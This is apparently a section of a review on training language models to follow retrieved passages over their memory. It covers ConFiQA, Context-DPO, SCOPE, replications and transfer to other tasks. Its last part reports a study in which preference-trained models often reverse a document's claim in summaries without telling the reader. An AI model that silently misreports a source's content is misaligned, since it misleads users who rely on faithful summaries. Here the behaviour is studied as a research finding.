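Bi and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). They wanted facts that language models would have learned well, so they chose subjects from Wikipedia's 1,000 most-visited pages, by monthly views, between 2016 and 2023. They selected 41 relations by hand, including capital, author, spouse and employer, and kept only triples in which the subject has a single object, so that each question has one answer. This gave them 30,295 triples about 5,042 entities.

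Context-DPO creates a knowledge conflict by replacing the object of a triple with another entity of the same type, for example changing Kyiv's continent to South America. This is the same kind of swap as Longpre and colleagues' corpus substitution, but it happens in a database before any passage exists.

For each triple, GPT-4 then wrote a passage of about 100 words that described the subject and had to mention the true object. A program then replaced the true object, including its aliases and grammatical variants, with the false one. Bi and colleagues worked in this order because a model asked to write a false passage may leave out the false fact or contradict it. The program left the rest of the description unchanged, so the passage also contains material irrelevant to the question, as retrieved passages usually do.

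Automatic word replacement produces some odd text. In one passage, the Indian film *Gully Boy* becomes American, and "Set in the streets of Mumbai" becomes "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because the program treated "in" as India's country code.

More seriously, the edited passages can retain traces of the true answer. One passage credits the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer and then praises "Williams' music". Another replaces Angela Merkel's position in Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) with "UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador", but the next sentence still begins "As the leader of the CDU". Mistral-7B answered that Merkel was the CDU's leader. Bi and colleagues print this as an example of a stubborn answer, although the passage supports it. Some answers that ConFiQA counts as errors are therefore defensible.

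The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions each.

| Set | Facts needed | Facts changed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (QA) | 1 | 1 | Which continent is Kyiv in? |
| Multi-hop reasoning (MR) | 2 to 4 | 1 | What is the currency of the country that *Gully Boy* comes from? |
| Multi-conflicts (MC) | 2 to 4 | All | Who is the head of state of Bobby Moore's country? |

A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts in which the object of one triple is the subject of the next. In the MR set, the chain continues with true facts after the altered one. For example, a passage that falsely describes *Gully Boy* as American correctly gives the US dollar as the American currency. In the MC set, every link is false. Both sets have equal numbers of chains with two, three and four links.

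ConFiQA was still in use in October 2026 as one of the four sources of PFaithBench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. ConFiQA suited PFaithBench because each of its questions has both an original and a counterfactual passage.

### From facts to a preference pair

The paper's main example is an MC question about Bobby Moore, who captained the England football team that won the 1966 World Cup. The true chain is (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom) followed by (United Kingdom, head of state, Charles III). The program changed Moore's citizenship to the United States, then changed the head of state of the United States from Joe Biden to Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

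GPT-4 wrote the question from the chain, with instructions to name only the starting point: "Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship?"

The passage first describes Moore as an American who "helped the American national team win the 1966 FIFA World Cup". It then describes the United States as "led by President Željko Komšić" and mentions the Statue of Liberty and the Grand Canyon.

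The passage and question form the prompt. A program, rather than a person or model, writes the two completions. It inserts each triple into a fixed sentence for its relation, such as "[subject] is a citizen of [target]", puts the sentences in order, and adds a final statement of the answer.

| | Chosen (faithful) | Rejected (stubborn) |
|---|---|---|
| First link | Moore is a citizen of the United States | Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom |
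| Second link | The head of state there is Željko Komšić | The head of state there is Charles III |
| Final answer | Željko Komšić | Charles III |

The training completions are therefore short chains of reasoning that end in an answer, even though the questions have short answers. Bi and colleagues designed them to resemble the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. Since both chains come from the database, pairs are very easy to make, and no one needs to check that the stubborn completion is true.

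The two chains about Moore are identical until "States" in one and "Kingdom" in the other. The shared opening cancels out of the DPO margin, so the training signal starts at that word. In the QA set, the whole completion is usually one sentence, such as "Kyiv is located in the continent of South America", and the two versions differ only in the disputed name. The cancellation is most complete for these one-entity pairs.

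The pair about Moore does not penalise a model that accepts from the passage that Moore is American but then answers "Joe Biden" from memory. The rejected chain instead starts from Moore being British and ends with Charles III. Its second link is true, and nothing in the passage contradicts it. In the scoring, "Joe Biden" would match neither the passage's answer nor the original one. This may be one reason why the training helped less with long chains than with single facts.

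### Results on ConFiQA

Bi and colleagues trained four open-weight models. The table gives P_c, the percentage of answers that match the passage's answer, before and after training. The last two columns give the gain in percentage points, averaged over the three sets, and the relative gain the paper reports.

| Model | QA | MR | MC | Mean gain (points) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 | 17.9 | 35% |
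| Llama3-8B-instruct | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 | 28.4 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 | 33.0 | 151% |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 | 44.9 | 280% |

P_c rose in all twelve cases, by 9 to 50 points. On the QA set, the share of stubborn answers fell from 25.6% to 3.3% for Llama2 and from 43.3% to 11.6% for Qwen2.

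When the passage contained several false facts, the trained models still got about half the questions wrong, and fewer than half of these errors were stubborn answers. After training, Llama2 gave the remembered answer to 12.3% of MC questions, half as often as before. But 35.0% of its answers matched neither the passage nor the true fact, compared with 36.5% before training. Training therefore reduced Llama2's reliance on memory without much improving its ability to follow a chain. Qwen2 improved in both respects, and its share of answers that matched neither fell from 46.3% to 23.8%.

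Rewording the prompt worked nearly as well as Context-DPO for Llama2 on the longer chains. With the combined opinion and instruction prompt of Zhou and colleagues, the untrained model reached 52.0% on MR and 50.7% on MC, within about two points of the trained model. For the other three models, Context-DPO beat this prompt by 16 to 37 points on every set.

Exact match also rose, from 0.5% to 64.7% for Llama2 on the QA set. This is hard to explain, because the training completions are full sentences and a model that imitated them would never score an exact match. DPO does not reward the words that both completions share, so the models may have learned to leave them out. But some of the trained models' answers printed in the paper, such as "Paul Allen is employed by United Nations", follow the training template word for word.

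### Where the 280% comes from

The 280% figure for Qwen2 is the mean of three relative increases in P_c: 210% on QA (from 24.0 to 74.3), 182% on MR (from 21.7 to 61.2) and 449% on MC (from 10.0 to 54.9). The MC result raises the mean because its starting score was so low. In percentage points, Qwen2 gained less on MC (44.9) than on QA (50.3), but the MC gain contributes more than twice as much to the mean.

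Averaging the three scores first gives a rise from 18.6% to 63.5%, a relative increase of 242%. If Qwen2 had started at 20.0 on MC and gained the same 44.9 points, the headline figure would have been 205%.

The same calculation reproduces the reported figures for Llama2 and Mistral to within rounding. For Llama3 it gives 99.5%, so the paper's headline figure of 78% is too low by its own method. The 78% is about the increase on the MR set alone.

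Relative gains also make the models hard to compare. Llama2 has the smallest, 35%, but after training it was the most faithful of the four on single facts. Gains in percentage points better reflect what a user would notice. On average, the training changed the outcome of about one question in six for Llama2 and nearly one in two for Qwen2. Bi and colleagues repeat the relative gains on the project's web page, where they also released the four trained models.

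### Tests on other data

The ConFiQA test questions share relations, sentence templates and passage style with the training pairs, and Bi and colleagues don't report how they divided the questions between training and testing. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on the same format.

They also tested the models on Natural Questions with swapped entities, following Longpre and colleagues, where the passages come from Wikipedia instead of GPT-4.

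| Model | Untrained | Opinion and instruction prompt | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 50.8 | 77.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 60.7 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 54.5 | 85.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 54.8 | 87.0 | 92.5 |

The table shows the percentage of answers that contain the substituted answer. The gains are large, and they can't come from learning ConFiQA's templates. But the scoring was looser here. For untrained Llama3, 60.7% of answers contained the substitute and 69.5% contained the original, so at least 30.2% contained both. An answer that mentions the substitute only to reject it would count as a success. The fall in answers containing the original, from 69.5% to 8.5% for Llama3, is therefore more convincing evidence that the trained model contradicted the passage less often.

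A further test used MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions that come with a one-line correction instead of a passage. In one example in the prompt, the correction is that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada, and the task is to name the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The answer, Ottawa, does not appear in the correction. The model has to combine the correction with two facts from its training, that Ivanka Trump is married to Kushner and that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 80.2% for Llama2, from 67.9% to 82.5% for Llama3, from 58.4% to 82.3% for Mistral and from 71.3% to 81.8% for Qwen2. A model that had only learned to copy names from the prompt would not have improved on these questions.

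Bi and colleagues also used 2,000 MQuAKE questions to measure how training changed the models' scores for the faithful answer. They looked at the first token where the faithful and stubborn answers differ, such as the second word in "United States" and "United Kingdom". The faithful token's average score, given as a percentage, rose by between 16.8 and 21.0 points. At this token, at least, training did not make both answers less likely, as DPO sometimes does with similar completions.

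Finally, they tested whether training had damaged the models' existing knowledge. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had the models choose among listed answers without a passage. The share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first fell from 32.9% to 31.7% for Llama2 and from 54.7% to 52.7% for Mistral, and rose by less than a point for the other two. Averaged over the four models, none of the three TruthfulQA scores changed by more than one point.

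This is good evidence that the training did not erase facts. Bi and colleagues also take it to show that the models' ability to generate text is intact, which a multiple-choice test can't establish. They recommend making this kind of training a standard part of preparing a model for use, but they list as limitations that they concentrated on specific knowledge conflicts and had not extensively tested the method in ordinary retrieval systems.

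### Does supervised fine-tuning fail?

The case for preference pairs depends on a comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Bi and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on the faithful chains from ConFiQA, without the stubborn ones. P_c for Llama2 on the QA set rose only from 61.5% to 63.2%. Across the four models and three sets, the average change was 0.9 points and the largest was 2.1. They conclude that imitation fails to teach faithfulness in general and that comparing two completions teaches it better.

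The result is surprising because Longpre and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, had made models much more faithful by fine-tuning them on counterfactual passages. It would be surprising even without that earlier work, because every faithful chain in ConFiQA repeats a false fact from the passage, and a model can't learn to predict these chains well without using the passage. The test questions were of the same kind.

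The fine-tuned models' scores other than P_c also hardly changed. For Llama2 on the QA set, stubborn answers fell from 25.6% to 25.2% and exact match from 0.5% to 0.4%. The simplest explanation is that the fine-tuning was too brief, or its learning rate too low, to change the models much. Readers can't check this, because Bi and colleagues give the batch settings for DPO (4 pairs at a time, accumulated over 8 steps) but no learning rate or number of passes through the data for either method.

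Two later teams ran SFT and Context-DPO as baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that SFT worked about as well as Context-DPO. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a reinforcement learning method. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a method that switches off some of a model's internal layers. The table gives the mean percentage of answers that match the passage over the three ConFiQA sets.

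| Tested by | Untrained | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 29.4 | 31.0 | 57.7 |
| Si and colleagues | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | 15.2 | 67.1 | 66.3 |

Context-DPO beat SFT by 26.7 points in the original paper but by only 2.6 in tests by Si and colleagues, while Huang and colleagues found SFT slightly ahead. Si and colleagues tested on 1,500 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points and the 2.6-point lead is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-7B, they found that Context-DPO led by only 0.8 points (70.6% against 69.8%).

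#### The training data

Si and colleagues made 10,000 new examples from Wikidata instead of fine-tuning on Bi and colleagues' chains. They used the same 41 relations and the same way of choosing popular entities. Half of the examples had counterfactual passages. The rest had true ones, and some of these examples required several steps of reasoning or mixed passages on different subjects. GPT-4o wrote the counterfactual passages directly from the false triples, avoiding the word replacement that garbled some of ConFiQA's passages.

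The answers in this data are bare names such as "Japan" rather than chains of sentences, so the whole training signal falls on the disputed fact. When the answer is a sentence such as "Kyiv is located in the continent of South America", SFT also trains on "is located in the continent of", which teaches the model nothing about whether to trust the passage. DPO avoids this because the words shared by the two answers cancel. Part of DPO's advantage over SFT in the original paper may therefore come from the template sentences.

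For Context-DPO, Si and colleagues reran the code that Bi and colleagues released. The two models therefore learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers.

#### The prompt and the scoring

The same untrained model scored 29.4% in one paper and 58.2% in another on questions from the same benchmark. The two papers used different prompts and scoring.

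Si and colleagues count any answer that contains the passage's answer as correct, even if it rejects that answer or also gives the original one. Bi and colleagues do not count either kind as correct. When a passage attributed *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura, untrained Llama3 replied that the author was "J.R.R. Tolkien, not Hikaru Nakamura". This reply is stubborn under Bi and colleagues' rule but would be correct under Si and colleagues' rule.

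However, the looser rule can't explain most of the difference. Si and colleagues also report exact match, which such a reply would fail. On the QA set, untrained Llama3 had an exact match of 60.0%, compared with the P_c of 35.8% that Bi and colleagues found. Exact match is stricter than P_c, so at least 24 points of the gap must have another cause.

The most likely cause is the prompt, in which Si and colleagues told the model to refer to the passages and to answer "with just a few words". A model limited to a few words has to pick one name and has no room to dispute the passage. The request for brevity probably mattered more than the reference to the passages, because adding "based on the given text" to the question had made Llama3 less faithful in Bi and colleagues' own tests.

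GPT-4o shows an even larger difference, following the passage on 12.1% of QA questions in Bi and colleagues' test and 52.2% in Si and colleagues'. This also weakens Bi and colleagues' finding that larger and newer models are less faithful, which they said needed more testing. With the short-answer prompt, Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 61.0%, 47.3%, 66.4% and 52.3% over the three sets, with no steady trend with size.

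Untrained Llama3 scored 58.2% in Si and colleagues' test, about the same as trained Llama3 in Bi and colleagues' test (57.7%). Context-DPO may therefore have partly taught the model to answer directly, which a few words in the prompt can also achieve. Training still helped under the better prompt, but Llama3 gained only 14.7 points, down from 28.4.

#### Other comparisons

Huang and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that a model can become faithful without seeing rejected answers. They treat ConFiQA as out-of-domain, so their fine-tuned model had presumably not been trained on its templates. On the QA set, SFT raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 26.2% to 78.0%, and Context-DPO raised it to 81.8%. SFT scored higher than Context-DPO on MR (61.4% against 58.9%) and MC (62.0% against 58.2%). KAFT, Li and colleagues' method of adding counterfactual and irrelevant passages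 to SFT, had a higher mean over the three sets than either, at 71.0%.

They also collected conflicts that arise without editing. They asked the model each question several times without a passage and kept the questions on which it gave the same answer at least half the time. From these, they selected the ones where two larger models agreed that this answer contradicted an accurate passage. In these cases the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, which is the problem retrieval is meant to fix. Across six sets of questions, the untrained model matched the passage 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 67.8% after SFT and 65.6% after Context-DPO. Both methods gained much less than on ConFiQA, mainly because the untrained model already did well.

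By contrast, Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, found a clear advantage for DPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on ConFide, their own set of answer pairs, whose rejected answers contain swapped names, distorted numbers or reversed relations. On 200 held-out questions with knowledge conflicts, the model still relied heavily on memory after SFT, while DPO shifted it markedly towards the passage. This agrees with Bi and colleagues, but it comes from one small model and a small test.

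*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* also found larger gains from DPO than from SFT on conflicting passages, but its DPO models were trained for three epochs on 4,500 pairs and its SFT models for two epochs on 1,500 examples.

The evidence suggests that Context-DPO works, but doesn't show that SFT can't achieve the same result. Measuring how much the rejected answers add would require training models with both methods on the same faithful answers, choosing the best learning rate and training length for each, and testing them with a prompt that asks for a short answer.

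## Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Context-DPO trains a model only on questions whose answers are names. Software that reads documents for people also has to summarise and simplify them, answer multiple-choice questions and write long answers. After comparing Context-DPO with SFT on ConFiQA, Si and colleagues tested the same trained models on ten other datasets.

### Results on eleven datasets

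| Dataset | Task | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | Answer from a counterfactual passage | 1,500 |
| FiQA | Answer the ConFiQA questions from the original, true passages | 1,500 |
| CNQ | Answer Natural Questions from passages with a swapped answer | 2,773 |
| FaithEval | Choose an answer to a science question when the passage supports a false one | 1,000 |
| FollowRAG | Answer ordinary questions from retrieved passages | 2,800 |
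| XSum | Summarise a BBC news article | 1,000 |
| WikiLarge | Rewrite a text in simpler language | 1,000 |
| CLAPNQ | Answer a question from a passage in two or three sentences | 600 |

FollowRAG counts as four datasets because it draws equally on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQSP. Its passages sometimes don't contain the answer, as happens with real search results.

FaithEval presents knowledge conflicts differently from ConFiQA. One question, reprinted in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), is about the most likely result of testing model buildings under earthquake conditions. The passage gives a long argument for the false claim that the main benefit is faster construction, so the faithful answer is "Buildings will be built faster". No single name in the passage reveals this answer. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but chose the passage's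 answer only 47.5% of the time when given one.

The three long-form tasks have no answer string to search for, so Si and colleagues scored the responses with MiniCheck, a small model that checks whether a text supports a statement. A response passes if MiniCheck finds that the source supports every statement in it, and the FaithScore is the percentage of responses that pass. A summary therefore fails if it has one unsupported clause, and a response consisting only of a phrase copied from the article would pass.

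The table gives accuracy for the first five rows and FaithScore for the last three.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, untrained | SFT | Context-DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| FiQA | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| CNQ | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| FaithEval | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 50.3 | 45.7 |
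| FollowRAG | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| XSum | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 55.2 | 60.2 |
| WikiLarge | 77.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 57.8 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| CLAPNQ | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 62.8 |

Context-DPO carried over well to CNQ for Llama, whose accuracy rose by 17.1 points, more than it did on ConFiQA. CNQ's questions go beyond ConFiQA's 41 relations, but the task is still to find the swapped name in the passage and repeat it. Qwen started much higher on CNQ and gained only 1.9 points.

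Both models got worse on FaithEval, Llama by 14.5 points and Qwen by 10.4. Sampling error on the difference between two scores is about 2 points, so it can't explain these falls. The training taught the models to accept false passages, yet it made them choose the false passage's answer less often on multiple-choice questions. SFT on short questions, which uses no rejected answers, also lowered FaithEval scores, though by less, so the rejected answers can't be the whole cause.

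The FollowRAG result matters most in practice because this is the setting where people want faithful models. Context-DPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen. Llama improved slightly on TriviaQA (60.2% to 62.3%) but lost between 1.5 and 2.5 points on each of the other three sets. Ordinary retrieved passages probably contradict a model's memory much less often than edited ones do, which would leave little for the training to improve.

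SFT did far more damage here, cutting Llama's FollowRAG accuracy by more than half. Every training passage supported an answer, so Llama may have learned to take an answer from any text it was given. But Qwen was trained on the same 10,000 examples and lost only 3.6 points, so this can't fully explain the drop. The damage from SFT is a better argument for Context-DPO than their nearly equal scores on ConFiQA.

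Llama's gains on the long-form tasks, between 0.6 and 1.1 points, are smaller than the sampling error. Qwen's FaithScore fell by 3.2 points on XSum and 4.4 on WikiLarge, and rose by 1.6 on CLAPNQ. Of these three changes, only the WikiLarge fall is about twice its sampling error. Si and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the quality of long responses, but they did not include responses from the Context-DPO models, so any loss of detail or fluency in those would go undetected.

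Averages over all these tasks can make the transfer look better than it was. When short answers are scored by exact match, Llama's average rose by 6.3 points after Context-DPO, from 47.7% to 54.0%. More than half of that rise comes from FiQA, where exact match rose from 11.4% to 40.9% while accuracy only went from 59.3% to 59.5%. Llama gave the right answer about as often as before, but in fewer words. When short answers are scored by accuracy instead, the average gain was 2.4 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

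### Pairs made from summaries

Training on summaries might help with short answers even if the reverse isn't true. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) made preference pairs for summaries and for sentences that describe a table.

Summaries need a different kind of rejected completion, because their errors are usually plausible additions. In one of the paper's examples, a table records that a man with pneumonia received antibiotics. A model might write "amoxicillin", a common treatment for pneumonia, but the table doesn't say which antibiotic he received. This error doesn't replace a name in the source, so a program can't create errors like it by swapping entities.

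SCOPE creates them by letting a model that can't see the document write part of the summary:

1. Duong and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the documents and their reference summaries.
2. For each remaining document, two models write a corrupted summary together. At each token, with probability α, the original pretrained model picks the next word from the summary so far, without access to the document. Otherwise the fine-tuned model picks it, with access to both.
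3. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference summary to the corrupted one.

The corrupted summaries are fluent because both models are, but they drift from the document towards what is generally likely, and a higher α makes them drift further. When α was low, the rejected summaries were close to what the model would have written anyway, and DPO lowered the probability of both completions until the model began to repeat itself. This resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found with similar completions. When α was high, the two summaries were so easy to tell apart that the model learned little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

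On XSum, Llama-2-7B's score on AlignScore, another automatic measure of how well the article supports the summary, rose from 56.3 after ordinary fine-tuning to 65.1 after SCOPE. GPT-4 judged the SCOPE summary more faithful in 61.0% of comparisons and less faithful in 36.3%. Overlap with the reference summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model had moved away from the patterns learned in ordinary fine-tuning, some of which were unfaithful. The choice of loss made little difference in a test on tables, where ORPO did about as well as DPO.

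Si and colleagues ran SCOPE on 10,000 XSum articles and gave the resulting models the same tests as the Context-DPO models. Llama improved by 6.1 points at summarising and 3.2 at simplifying text, while Qwen improved by 4.9 and 14.2. Both models improved slightly at long answers, but their results on short answers were mixed.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Llama-3-8B, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match |
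|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 → 64.6 | 49.2 → 35.7 | 61.0 → 47.9 | 52.5 → 39.3 |
| FiQA | 59.3 → 68.7 | 11.4 → 7.1 | 68.4 → 60.9 | 13.2 → 12.9 |
| CNQ | 45.2 → 60.6 | 37.8 → 33.8 | 68.2 → 55.3 | 55.3 → 50.2 |
| FaithEval | 52.0 → 55.7 | – | 56.1 → 52.3 | – |
| FollowRAG | 44.8 → 46.2 | 31.1 → 30.1 | 45.3 → 46.0 | 32.6 → 30.6 |

Llama's accuracy rose on all five tests, but its exact match fell wherever that measure applied, presumably because the model had begun to answer in sentences. Some of the accuracy gain may come from Si and colleagues' loose scoring rule, which gives longer responses more chances to be marked correct. Qwen lost about 13 points of accuracy on both counterfactual sets, and longer answers can't explain a loss under that rule. Training on pairs made from summaries therefore improved other kinds of writing more reliably than it improved short answers.

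Duong and colleagues found smaller gains when they applied SCOPE to a general-purpose model. For Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions, AlignScore on XSum rose by 1.9 points, compared with 8.8 for the specialised model. The average score across five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed (49.4% and 49.6%).

### Other tests of the same training

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* directly contradicts the FaithEval result. It also trained models with DPO on ConFiQA pairs, but reports that they became more faithful on FaithEval.

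The two papers used different questions and scores. Si and colleagues used all 1,000 questions, whereas the audit used only those that each model could answer correctly without a passage. The audit's update rate leaves out answers that match neither the passage nor the model's memory, whereas accuracy counts them as failures.

An invented example shows how both results could be true of one model. Suppose that before training, it gives the passage's answer to 52 of 100 questions, the remembered answer to 30, and something unrecognisable to 18. After training, the numbers are 40, 15 and 45. Accuracy has fallen from 52% to 40%, but the update rate has risen from 63% (52 of 82) to 73% (40 of 55). The model relies less on memory, but fewer of its answers are in a form that the scoring program accepts. Si and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether this happened to their models.

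*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* retested Context-DPO as a baseline for its own method, which detects conflicts from a model's internal activations. This test is stricter than the original in one way, because it divides ConFiQA into 13,500 training examples and a separate test set. Training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows exact match before and after Context-DPO. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the version used here has altered facts.

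| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, single facts (QA) | 49.0 → 76.7 | 44.0 → 52.7 | 64.2 → 63.9 |
| ConFiQA, one false link (MR) | 41.3 → 66.9 | 21.5 → 31.9 | 55.1 → 55.0 |
| ConFiQA, all links false (MC) | 22.5 → 67.7 | 12.5 → 28.3 | 50.2 → 50.1 |
| FaithEval | 53.1 → 53.7 | 37.7 → 31.8 | 23.8 → 24.0 |
| SQuAD with conflicts | 46.0 → 45.8 | 37.5 → 37.6 | 44.9 → 44.9 |

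Qwen3-8B's scores changed by at most 0.3 points on any test, including held-out questions of the kind it had trained on. The model learned almost nothing from the training, so these results can't show whether the training transfers. It had room to improve, since three other methods raised its exact match on the MC set above 80%. The most likely cause is the training settings. For Context-DPO, the researchers reused the LoRA configuration of their own method, and settings that suit imitation may be too weak for DPO on some models.

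The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative. It gained 45 points on the MC set and nothing on SQuAD, although both contain altered facts and require short answers. The SQuAD result seems to conflict with the large gains that Bi and colleagues and Si and colleagues found on swapped Natural Questions. But Llama may have had little room to improve on SQuAD. No other training method raised its exact match there above 53.3%, and the untrained model scored 64.5 on F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Many of the answers that failed exact match were probably right but had a word too many or too few.

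### Answer format

Differences in answer format could explain much of the loss on FaithEval. Context-DPO trains models on sentences about named entities, and Si and colleagues' SFT trains them on bare names. Neither trains models to select from a list, and the FaithEval score depends on a program recognising the selected option.

A FaithEval score can fall a long way for reasons that have little to do with whether a model trusts the passage. The best evidence for this comes from a prompting method, which leaves the model unchanged. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also tested the opinion and instruction prompt of Zhou and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt raised exact match on the MC set from 22.5% to 57.3%, but lowered it on FaithEval from 53.1% to 15.1%. Mistral and Qwen3 showed the same pattern. The weights were identical in each comparison, so the model can't have lost an ability.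 Asking what "Bob" thinks is a natural way to get a name out of a passage, but it apparently leads the model to word its answer to a science question differently.

Context-DPO brought no improvement on FollowRAG, even though the questions and answers there have much the same form as in Natural Questions. Differences in format therefore can't explain every case where the training fails to carry over.

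Training on short answers could also teach a model to copy. Si and colleagues saw this after ordinary GRPO on short questions, when the trained model replied "Comedy clubs" to a request to summarise an article about a comedy club. There is little sign of this after Context-DPO. A copied phrase passes MiniCheck easily, so a model that copied would get a very high FaithScore, but the scores after Context-DPO moved by only a few points in either direction.

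### Narrow training data

ConFiQA's 41 relations, popular subjects and fixed sentence templates cover a small part of what people ask about documents. A model can do well on such data by learning a narrow rule, such as repeating the name next to the subject. This rule would work on swapped Natural Questions but fail on FaithEval, where the model has to follow an argument.

However, short questions alone don't make a model learn such a rule. Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, which rewards long and short answers together, raised Llama's FaithEval accuracy to 74.6% using the same 10,000 examples as their SFT model. The model trained with reinforcement learning also reasons before it answers, which may help it follow the passage's argument.

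The same problem appears in research on factuality. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, where the preferred biography in each pair had fewer factual errors. The task has no source passage, so the training concerns truth rather than faithfulness, but the results show how far preferences about one kind of text extend to others. The table gives scores before and after DPO, as the percentage of stated facts that were correct in the first two rows and as accuracy in the last two.

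| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (as in training) | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended explanations | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short questions about people | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

Both models improved on long texts but got worse at short questions. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to "under-alignment", meaning that training hardly changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. To test this, they checked how often DPO changed the rank of the words a model chose. Such changes were less than a third as common in open-ended explanations as in biographies.

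This supports their account of the explanations task, where scores rose slightly, but it doesn't explain the losses on other tasks. Llama-3's accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 27 points, and the word-rank test covered neither that model nor those questions. Training on biographies seems to have made Llama-3 worse on these questions, perhaps by making it more likely to supply details when it should reject the question.

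Llama-2's accuracy on short questions fell further as Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs. They made a second kind of pair by splitting the biographies into single facts, asking the model whether each was true, and pairing its right and wrong replies. With 2,063 of these short pairs added, Llama-3's accuracy on short questions rose to 77.3%, above where it started, and its accuracy on false-premise questions recovered to 67.3%.

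Karouzos and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety at an earlier stage of training. When they added news summaries to the fine-tuning before DPO, the judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries 68.5% of the time, up from 38.3%, even though the preference pairs still came only from Reddit. Using preference pairs about news instead helped further, but the model then produced very similar summaries each time it was sampled.

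Some papers avoid the need for transfer by building preference pairs for their own task, as TrueBrief does for summaries and RAC does for clarifying questions.

### Preference data that work against faithfulness

Faithfulness training starts from instruction-tuned models, which have usually already had preference training for helpfulness and safety. In that earlier training, raters may have rejected a completion because it repeated something harmful, even when the task was to report what a document said. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects summaries.

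The dataset contains 940 pairs of documents written in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair are the same except that one makes a claim that models accept and the other makes the opposite claim. Topics include health, social bias, general facts and mathematics, with matters of opinion as a control. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, even if it adds a separate disclaimer. The FaithGap is the percentage of faithful summaries for documents with the accepted claim minus the percentage for documents with the opposite claim.

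Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see at which stage the gap arose.

| Model | FaithGap after SFT | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

DPO also changed how the summaries went wrong. On safety topics, the share of the 70B Tulu model's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that reversed the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedged summaries remained rare. The documents' formal style probably makes reversals more common. On 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models produced only two reversals in 4,592 responses, though they often softened the claims.

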